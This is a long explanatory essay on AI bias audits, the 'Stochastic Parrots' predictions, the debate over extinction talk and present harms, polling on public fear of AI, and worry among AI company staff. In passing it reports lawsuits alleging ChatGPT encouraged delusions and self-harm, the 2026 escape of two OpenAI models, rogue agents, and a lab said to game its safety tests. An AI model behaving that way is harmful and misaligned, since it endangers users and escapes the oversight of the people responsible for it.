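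In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave later critics a vocabulary for describing bias. They called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. This excludes random faults, which are not systematic, and refusing credit to people who never repay it, which is not unfair. Bias may come from prejudice that existed before the software, as when a loan program marks down applicants from poor neighbourhoods. It may come from a technical choice, as when airline booking systems showed a few flights per screen and travel agents mostly booked from the first one. It may also emerge later, when society changes. The software that matched American medical graduates to hospitals dated from a time when few couples applied together, and it served couples badly once many did. Designers can cause any of these biases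 without meaning to, so an investigator has to look at a system's results and cannot rely on its makers' intentions.

### ProPublica and the COMPAS score

In May 2016 ProPublica examined the results of COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to be arrested again. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that American courts use scores like these when deciding who can go free, including when setting bond.

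ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Through a public records request, the reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 scored before trial and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. They found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. They counted a person as reoffending after an arrest for a new crime within two years, excluding traffic tickets, and had two years of information on 7,214 people. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated 5 and above as "higher risk" because, according to the vendor's guide, supervisors pay more attention to such scores.

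| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those not rearrested, share rated higher risk | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Of those rearrested, share rated low risk | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Of those rated higher risk, share rearrested | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that the score was biased against Black defendants. The vendor, Northpointe (now equivant), rejected that conclusion "unequivocally" in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued, using the kind of comparison in the last row, that a higher-risk rating predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups, which ProPublica's own figures also show.

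Both sides had calculated correctly, and mathematicians soon proved that an imperfect score usually cannot meet both standards. Let *p* be the share of a group who are rearrested, *v* the share of higher-risk ratings that turn out right, and *m* the share of rearrested people whom the score rated low. Then the share of people wrongly rated higher risk, among those not rearrested, is

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

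In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested. Suppose that in both groups, 60% of defendants rated higher risk were rearrested, and 35% of those rearrested had been rated lower risk. Among defendants who were not rearrested, 46% of Black defendants and 28% of white defendants would still have been wrongly rated higher risk. Fixing the code cannot remove this gap, so courts have to choose which kind of error matters more. The rearrest figures are also open to dispute, because they partly reflect where police patrol.

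The data also had faults. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* conceded that four of 10,985 records in one analysis contained overlapping dates, which did not change the result. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had made a more important mistake by keeping too many rearrested people in the two-year data. This inflates *p* and the last row of the table. It does not affect the first two rows, because each is calculated only from people who were rearrested or only from people who were not, so the mistake does not change ProPublica's central finding.

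Outsiders still could not inspect the formula to check which inputs it used. In 2018, an article in *Science Advances* reported that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained people recruited online, and said that the software used 137 inputs. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant called this number a serious error because most of those items describe a defendant's needs and do not enter the risk score.

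### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, studied products that anyone could test, which label a photograph of a face as male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) first examined two standard photograph collections and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. A product could do well on such a collection and still fail on darker faces.

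They therefore assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped into lighter and darker halves. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through services sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The last two columns of the table below give the gap, in percentage points, between each product's best and worst group, in that test and in a repeat in August 2018.

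| Error rate | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 34.4 | 16.7 |

Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, and a company quoting only that figure would have hidden the problem. Most of the darker faces came from African parliaments, whose portraits tended to be of lower quality, so bad photographs might have explained the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by analyzing only the South African portraits, which were of good quality and included a wide range of skin types. The same pattern appeared, and every face that Microsoft's product got wrong in that group belonged to a darker-skinned woman.

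All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. IBM announced an error rate of 3.5% for darker women, but the 2018 repeat put it at 17%, because IBM had counted only answers given with at least 99% confidence. Companies that the original study had not named did worse, and Amazon's product misclassified 31% of darker women. Amazon objected that labelling someone's sex is a different task from identifying a person. That is true, but when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-matching algorithms in 2019, it found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

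Few warnings about AI have produced a response so quickly. Anyone could buy access to the systems and repeat the test, the study compared competing firms by name, and fixing the problem improved the products. Improving accuracy did less to answer the objection that police should not have the technology at all, since a more accurate face recognition system is also a better tool for surveillance. In June 2020, during protests over police racism, IBM left the face recognition market, and Microsoft and Amazon suspended sales to police.

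### Checking the predictions of "Stochastic Parrots"

Gebru next turned to language models, with the linguist Emily Bender and others. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words by probability, "without any reference to meaning". A dispute over the paper had ended in Gebru's departure from Google before it appeared. The paper came out more than a year and a half before ChatGPT, so its warnings were predictions, and enough time has passed to check them.

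**People will read fluent text as if someone meant it.** Readers automatically imagine a speaker behind words, the paper argued, and so they trust text for which nobody is accountable. Of the paper's warnings, this one has held up best. In October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. In an earlier suit, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him. OpenAI answered that he had got around its safeguards and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. These are allegations, and it is hard to prove what caused a suicide. The paper did not foresee this particular harm, though Weizenbaum had come closer to doing so in 1976. Its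 examples were extremist recruitment and a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after software mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them".

**Models will reproduce and amplify the prejudices of the web.** Models are still biased, but the direction of the bias is harder to predict than the paper implied. In 2025 the researcher David Rozado gave 22 models pairs of equally qualified CVs, one under a male name and one under a female name, and the models chose the woman about 57% of the time. Post-training may explain why the results do not simply mirror the web. Users can pass the bias on. In a University of Washington experiment the same year, people who screened job applicants with a severely biased AI system followed its preferences in about 90% of cases.

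**Training data will become too large to document.** Bender and colleagues recommended collecting only as much data as a developer can document. No frontier company has done so. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Bender and colleagues also warned that users could extract private information from models, especially larger ones. Models can memorise training data. Researchers showed in 2025 that one of Meta's models had memorised most of the first Harry Potter book, though a famous novel is easier to memorise than one person's address.

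**Environmental harm will grow, and the wrong people will bear it.** The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030, mainly because of AI. Google put the median text request to its Gemini model at 0.24 watt-hours in 2025, less than a laptop uses in a minute, but total use has grown because people and companies make many more requests. It is harder to establish who is harmed. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" asked whether people in the Maldives should bear the environmental harm from English models when nobody built similar ones for Dhivehi, their language. Today's models handle many small languages, though usually less well than English.

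**People will use models to deceive.** The paper mentioned automated term papers. In a 2025 survey of British undergraduates, 88% said they had used generative AI for assessed work. Most used it for tasks such as explaining concepts, but 18% had put its text directly into their submissions. Evidence on mass propaganda is weaker. OpenAI's 2025 reports describe political influence campaigns that used its models, but most of these campaigns reached few real people.

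Bender and colleagues warned that models would freeze old social attitudes, because they thought even large corporations probably could not afford to retrain often enough to keep up with changing language. They were wrong about the economics. The leading companies release new models several times a year and let them search the web.

**Larger models may be a dead end.** The paper asked whether the effort going into language models was leading researchers "down the garden path", away from real language understanding. Of the paper's warnings, this one has held up worst. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes how the models' explosive growth surprised many language researchers, and AI systems have since proved long-standing conjectures. One defence is that the paper was about systems trained only to predict text, whereas companies now also train models with rewards and connect them to tools. Margaret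 Mitchell, a co-author, has since said that these systems are not stochastic parrots. Whether they understand anything remains a philosophical question, but a forecast that they would stop being useful without understanding would have failed. Bender has not changed her mind, and in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) she argues that the term does not refer to any coherent set of technologies.

The paper's claims seem best treated separately, since their record is mixed. A capable chatbot can still mislead a lonely user, and greater fluency probably makes the danger worse.

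### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many of these critics came to see the warnings about losing control of AI as part of the problem. In 2023 Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna urged people to focus on real harms instead of "end-of-humanity hype". The journal *Nature* published an editorial that June headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Even before ChatGPT, some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried that vivid stories about superintelligence drew attention away from pressing issues.

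*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the claims that the objection depends on, including that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and that the hype then draws effort away from present harms. Either claim could be false. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, in which case the fear did not produce the hype. The paper does grant that technology executives could cause distraction when they resist regulation and promote self-regulation.

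Others deny that the two subjects compete. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make catastrophes more likely, which would give even someone who cares only about extinction a reason to care about misinformation. If AI-written falsehoods weaken public trust, for instance, a government will find it harder to manage a pandemic.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether news about existential risk from AI distracts ordinary readers from its immediate harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments from February to June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as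 an existential threat. Another read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that what the groups read would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

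The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first study, ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harm also rose by 0.18 points. Across all groups in the third study, participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

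The one contrary result came from the second study, in which people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the many hypotheses tested, and the third study, with 4,800 people, did not replicate it. There is therefore good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make readers stop caring about bias or job losses, but weaker evidence that they have no effect on that concern. The experiments did not measure what years of such coverage might do.

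Campaigners might instead worry that talk of extinction attracts too little support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health.

None of this research shows what happens to lawmakers or funders. A survey participant can rate every danger highly, but a legislative committee has a limited number of hearing days, and a foundation that spends a million dollars on preventing loss of control cannot spend the same million on auditing court software. Distraction could therefore occur in committees and foundations even if everyone in them cared about both. Officials also differ from the public in what they know and who lobbies them, and researchers usually survey them separately, as in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance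 of AI*. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention as open questions, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

Testing the institutional claim would require records of bills, hearings and grants, and a way to separate the effect of extinction warnings from the effect of ChatGPT, which was released at almost the same time. Individual cases support each side. Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 concentrated on the most advanced models, and critics complained about this focus, but President Biden's executive order of the same week covered discrimination as well as catastrophic risks.

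## How public attention rose after ChatGPT

Lawmakers tend to deal with problems that voters are already thinking about. Political scientists use "salience" to mean how much attention an issue gets and how important people think it is. Salience differs from agreement, because a person can accept that AI might cause a catastrophe but rarely think about it.

### How researchers measure salience

One measure of public attention is Google Trends, which reports a term's share of all searches in a given place, scaled so that the busiest period scores 100. A week in which "AI" had half its peak share would score 50. The index shows when interest rose but not why, since it counts a student who wants help with an essay the same as a frightened parent. Researchers also count news articles, but those counts reflect editors' choices more than readers' interest. Page views measure readers' interest more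 directly. The Wikimedia Foundation reported that the article on ChatGPT was the most viewed on English Wikipedia in 2023, with more than 49 million views.

Pollsters usually ask an open question to find out what people consider politically important. Gallup (2026) asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In July 2026, 28% of 1,200 adults named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration and 11% the cost of living. The closest category to AI, "advancement of computers/technology", rounded to zero in six of the first seven months of 2026 and reached 1% in April. Some worry about AI may be counted under other categories, because a person who fears losing work to a machine might answer "jobs".

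Closed questions give very different results. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of American voters called it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI. But the pollster had raised the subject, and respondents can easily call one more thing important. AI ranks lower when people must choose. Only 6% of the senior congressional staff polled for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters in the November 2026 midterm elections, while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living.

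Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* seems to contradict this. It reports that the polling firm Blue Rose Research found AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. But each of those three scored 1% or less on Gallup's open question in July, so AI could outrank all of them and still be a minor issue.

### Why people can agree with a warning and ignore it

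The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, in which 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but didn't name AI, leaving about 2% who expected extinction and named it. So roughly one in 14 of the voters who expected extinction named AI as a top issue, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else. Allowing for rounding, those rates are almost the same, so expecting extinction made hardly any difference to whether a voter treated AI as a top political issue.

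One reason is that people readily tell pollsters they are concerned. In April 2023 YouGov, an online polling company, asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction. AI came fifth, with 46% at least somewhat concerned, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). A quarter were concerned about an alien invasion, which suggests roughly how many people will express concern about almost anything a poll names. Before naming any cause, YouGov also asked about the end of the human race, and only 43% were concerned. Anyone who worries that AI will end humanity should also worry that humanity will end, so this figure should have been higher. Naming a cause probably made the danger easier to picture.

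The word "concerned" is also ambiguous, since some people may mean that extinction is likely and others that it would be terrible. When YouGov (2025) instead asked 1,128 adults to choose up to three of the most likely causes of extinction, the most common answers were nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%).

Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger from AI will remain theoretical for most voters until they see it in their own lives. He compares it with abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022. If he is right, the low priority voters give AI risk now is a poor guide to how they would react to a serious accident.

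### ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023

A million people signed up for ChatGPT within five days of its release on 30 November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. By March 2023, 58% of American adults had heard of it, though only 14% had tried it.

Public concern about AI rose sharply in 2023. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) continues a series of surveys that ask whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who said it did was 37% in 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023, and it stayed close to 52% for the next two years.

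#### "Pause Giant AI Experiments"

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter called "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The institute had also organised the cautious letter of 2015, but this time it called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably. If the laboratories would not do so quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Developers and independent experts were to use the pause to agree on safety rules, which outside experts would audit.

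The signers included Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. The institute did not check the early signatures well enough, and some were fake, including one in the name of Yann LeCun, who opposed the letter.

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought six months was far too short. In *Time* magazine, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots" replied that the letter focused on imaginary digital minds and ignored the people companies were already harming. Sam Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause, and added that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5.

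No major laboratory paused. Musk himself launched a competitor, xAI, that July. Many signers had not expected a pause. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, contacted the first hundred signers and found that relatively few of those who replied feared an imminent threat to humanity. Several had signed to start a public discussion, which the letter did.

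#### The Statement on AI Risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google earlier that month. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, though none of them had signed the call for a pause. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign the statement.

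Like the letter of 2015, the sentence was easy to sign because it named no policy, deadline or company. That made it almost useless as a demand, but the signatures meant sceptics could no longer say that only outsiders took extinction seriously. Some critics suspected the executives of wanting rules that would burden smaller competitors, or of advertising how powerful their products were. Neither motive would explain why Hinton signed, since he no longer had a product to sell. Politicians soon took notice, and that September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the sentence out in her annual address to the European Parliament.

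### What AI researchers expected

Famous signers may not be typical of their field. The best evidence about ordinary researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who have published at the leading AI conferences. Katja Grace and colleagues described the larger of the group's two recent surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
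|---|---|---|
| Dates | June to August 2022 | October 2023 |
| Researchers invited | Authors at two conferences | Authors at six conferences and journals |
| Replies | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% |
| Median probability that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% | 5% |
| Median probability that this happens because people cannot control AI | 10% | 10% |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2060 | 2047 |

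One random group of researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another estimated the probability that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. The second group's median answer was twice as high, even though an outcome cannot be less likely than one of the ways it could happen. Since the groups were different, no individual necessarily gave contradictory answers. But the result resembles the one YouGov got from the public, and it suggests that many researchers were guessing.

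The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. In 2023 the mean for the general question was about 16%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Still, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

The response rate was 15 to 17%, and researchers who worry about AI might have been more willing to reply. Campaigners have sometimes ignored such limits. In a widely watched talk in March 2023, the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction from losing control of AI. The figure came from 162 answers to one question in the 2022 survey.

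The 2022 survey closed three months before ChatGPT appeared, and its median estimates of the risk of catastrophe were the same as those of the October 2023 survey. The publicity of 2023 therefore did not create the concern among researchers. However, the date by which they expected very capable machines moved 13 years earlier in a single year.

### What the public has told pollsters

Few figures for public opinion can be compared over time because, as Our World in Data points out, most surveys are snapshots. YouGov is one of the few companies that repeat their questions. The title of its *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) is the start of the question, which continues "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table combines people who were very or somewhat concerned. The 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs, and the 2025 figures come from YouGov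 (2025).

| Date | Americans asked | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| March 2025 | Adult citizens | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |

YouGov polled people about AI and extinction in April 2023, then repeated the poll that month because critics had complained about it. Just before asking about extinction, the first poll had asked about a pause and quoted the letter's phrase "profound risks to society and humanity". In the repeat, YouGov moved the pause question to the end, also asked about eight other threats, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10% did. The total was the same, so the question order probably had not inflated it.

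Concern then fell by ten points before it rose again. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows a similar dip on a different question. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Public worry did not simply grow with the models' abilities, which improved greatly in 2024.

Concern that AI could end humanity has also become more politically divided. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In the Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September, reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents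 and 29% of Republicans.

Other polls that month produced larger numbers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reported that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". This is 30 points above YouGov's last total, but the two figures are not directly comparable. YouGov asked about AI ending the human race, and more people will naturally worry about the much weaker idea that it could potentially threaten survival.

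The press did not always distinguish between believing in a risk and being terrified of it. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. That same week, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported a Politico poll on whether AI could destroy humanity. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults in the spring how they felt about advances in AI, however, 54% chose "cautious", 47% chose "concerned", and only 23% chose "scared".

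The September polls had largely similar results on what should be done about AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Asked about the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans favoured slowing AI development but not stopping it.

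In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of public warnings in September 2026. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute compared opinion over a longer period by asking people what would make them more comfortable with AI. In a survey that began in late 2022, 62% of about 4,000 British adults chose laws and regulation, and two years later 72% of about 3,500 did. These answers measure demand for regulation, which can rise without people becoming more afraid of AI.

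### Which explanations fit the figures?

Americans' concern about AI rose in early 2023 and again from 2025, possibly for different reasons. Commentators usually suggest four causes: people tried the tools themselves, prominent scientists and executives endorsed the warnings, companies reported alarming incidents, and voters came to resent AI because of jobs and data centres.

Pollsters cannot separate the effect of the AI tools on public opinion in 2023 from the effect of the endorsements. Pew's 14-point increase came between December 2022 and August 2023, a period that includes the spread of ChatGPT, both open letters and Hinton's departure. Some evidence suggests, however, that the endorsements had only a modest effect. YouGov's figure was 46% in April, before the executives signed the Statement on AI Risk, and 43% in November. It should have risen if their signatures had caused lasting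 alarm.

In April 2023, YouGov also tested directly whether an endorsement changed support for a six-month pause. It randomly split its sample into groups and worded the question differently for each. Among respondents who were not told about the letter, 57% supported a pause and 22% opposed it. Among those told that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one, 61% supported it and 19% opposed it. Among those also told the critics' reply, 60% supported it and 20% opposed it. With only about 330 people in each group, differences this small could be chance. Many respondents had probably already heard about the letter, though, which would hide part of its influence.

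#### Using the tools

In April 2023, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Age may account for much of this difference, because frequent users tended to be young, and 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over.

More recent surveys suggest the opposite. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed about 1,300 adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, with 1,241 people taking part both times. In the summer, 54% of those who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the United States over the next ten years, compared with 29% of heavy users. Familiarity may reassure people, or people who dislike AI may avoid it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March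 that use was increasing while opinions worsened, but the people using AI more were not necessarily the ones whose opinions worsened. In the Annenberg survey, heavy use fell from 38% to 34% between the two waves.

#### Jobs and data centres

Questions that pollsters have repeated make it possible to check the economic explanations more closely.

| Question | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs over ten years (Gallup) | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |
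| AI will lead to fewer jobs (Pew Research Center) | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Workers concerned that AI will cost them their own job, hours or pay (YouGov; YouGov) | 35% (July 2023) | 36% (April 2026) |
| AI's effects on society will be negative (YouGov; YouGov) | 34% (December 2024), 47% (June 2025) | 46% (April 2026) |
| Opposed to new data centres in their area (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |
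| AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |

People's fear of losing their own jobs has hardly changed in nearly three years, so it cannot explain the recent rise. More people now believe that AI will take jobs in general. That belief might well make voters angrier with AI companies, but no pollster has shown that it makes them more afraid of extinction.

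Opposition to data centres rose by 12 points in four months. The increase was just as large among people who answered both Annenberg surveys, so a change in who took part did not cause it. Those same people did not become significantly more pessimistic about AI's effect on the country. A new data centre may raise electricity bills and use local land and water, and a resident can object to one without having an opinion about superintelligence. Politicians who campaign against data centres are responding to real discontent, but their supporters do not necessarily accept the control argument.

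#### Incidents and warnings in 2026

Several shocks came close together in the summer of 2026, including the escape of the two OpenAI models and the July petition, and more warnings followed in September. YouGov published no total for its extinction question between June 2025 and these events, so its figures cannot show how much of the rise came after them. Quinnipiac's results give some reason to doubt that much of it did. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Even after weeks of news about rogue AI agents, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own.

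Any explanation also has to account for why liberals became more worried and conservatives did not. Resentment of data centres does not explain the difference, since opposition to them rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. Regular use of AI does not explain it either, since YouGov (2026) found in March that only 18% of very liberal Americans used AI regularly, compared with 28% of the very conservative. A party divide had also appeared before the summer's incidents. In February and March, YouGov asked 2,177 people whether they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans said they were.

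A likelier reason is that the Trump administration has championed the AI industry since 2025, and many Americans judge an industry partly by which politicians support it. Nobody has tested this properly. Party also poorly predicts what any one person thinks. In a survey by Clearer Thinking, political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI, and the researchers' model explained only 8% of the variation between people.

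## How concern among employees has grown

Pollsters have asked the American public much the same question about AI and extinction since 2023, but nobody has published a comparable series of polls of frontier AI company employees. Showing that employees' concern has grown would require asking a random sample of them the same question in different years. The available evidence consists of a few interviews and questionnaires with people who chose to take part, reporting from unnamed sources, and signatures on open letters. Employees have talked to reporters and signed letters far more often since 2023, which could be because more of them are worried or because speaking has become easier.

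### Interviews and surveys of staff

The first substantial evidence came in March 2024 from Gladstone AI, a company that the US State Department had commissioned to study the national security risks of advanced AI. Its staff spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes what some of these employees said in private. One thought their company was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another feared that their company could not contain the human-level system it expected to build soon. A person with direct knowledge of one laboratory believed it was gaming its own safety tests.

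The interviews for Gladstone's report establish that some employees at some of these companies were seriously worried by early 2024, but readers cannot work out what share of the staff they made up. The report names neither the employees nor their companies, and its figure of 200 covers everyone consulted. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, said the project had become a "clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their employers would avoid catastrophe, and these researchers had the most reason to talk. Harris added that many of the worried employees hesitated to speak publicly because they expected to lose their influence over later decisions. If he was right, public statements at the time understated private concern, and some of the later increase in warnings came from people who were already worried.

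A better documented set of interviews followed in August and September 2025. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about AI systems that help build frontier models. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left one, and the rest came from universities, other firms and non-profits. Twenty said that automating AI research was one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities to themselves.

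The company researchers took the possibility of explosive progress more seriously than the academics did. Inside knowledge may be the reason, but people who expect explosive progress may also be more likely to take jobs where they think it will happen.

The 80% figure (20 out of 25) can't be applied to AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 14% agreed to an interview. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", and another ten through recommendations and professional contacts, some made in a training programme for alignment researchers. People who already thought about the subject were therefore more likely to be in the sample. The researchers also interviewed each person only once, so their results cannot show a trend.

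The most dramatic percentages come from a weaker source. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of "AI workers" said they had kept quiet about a concern in a meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. In the same survey, 72% said they would support a pause. The question about silence covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so the 82% could include people who ignored an exaggerated sales claim as well as people who feared a catastrophe. "AI workers" is also a much wider category than the staff of the few companies that train frontier models.

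The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports employees who want to raise a concern, has designed a survey only for staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI developed the questions with Coventry University, and they cover what concerns people are aware of, what stops them from speaking, and how their employers evaluate the concerns they raise. AIWI also includes trivial questions that only an insider should be able to answer, to catch impostors. It promises to collect no metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the form, an inconsistency that a cautious employee might notice. AIWI intends to publish a report, but even many responses would not show what share of staff are worried, because people with a concern are more likely to open a whistleblowing group's questionnaire.

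The companies could easily do better, since they know who their employees are and can ask all of them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of the companies' published safety policies, found that only xAI's mentions employee surveys. That policy proposes asking staff for their views and projections about developments such as benchmark results, so the answers would show what staff predict more than how worried they are.

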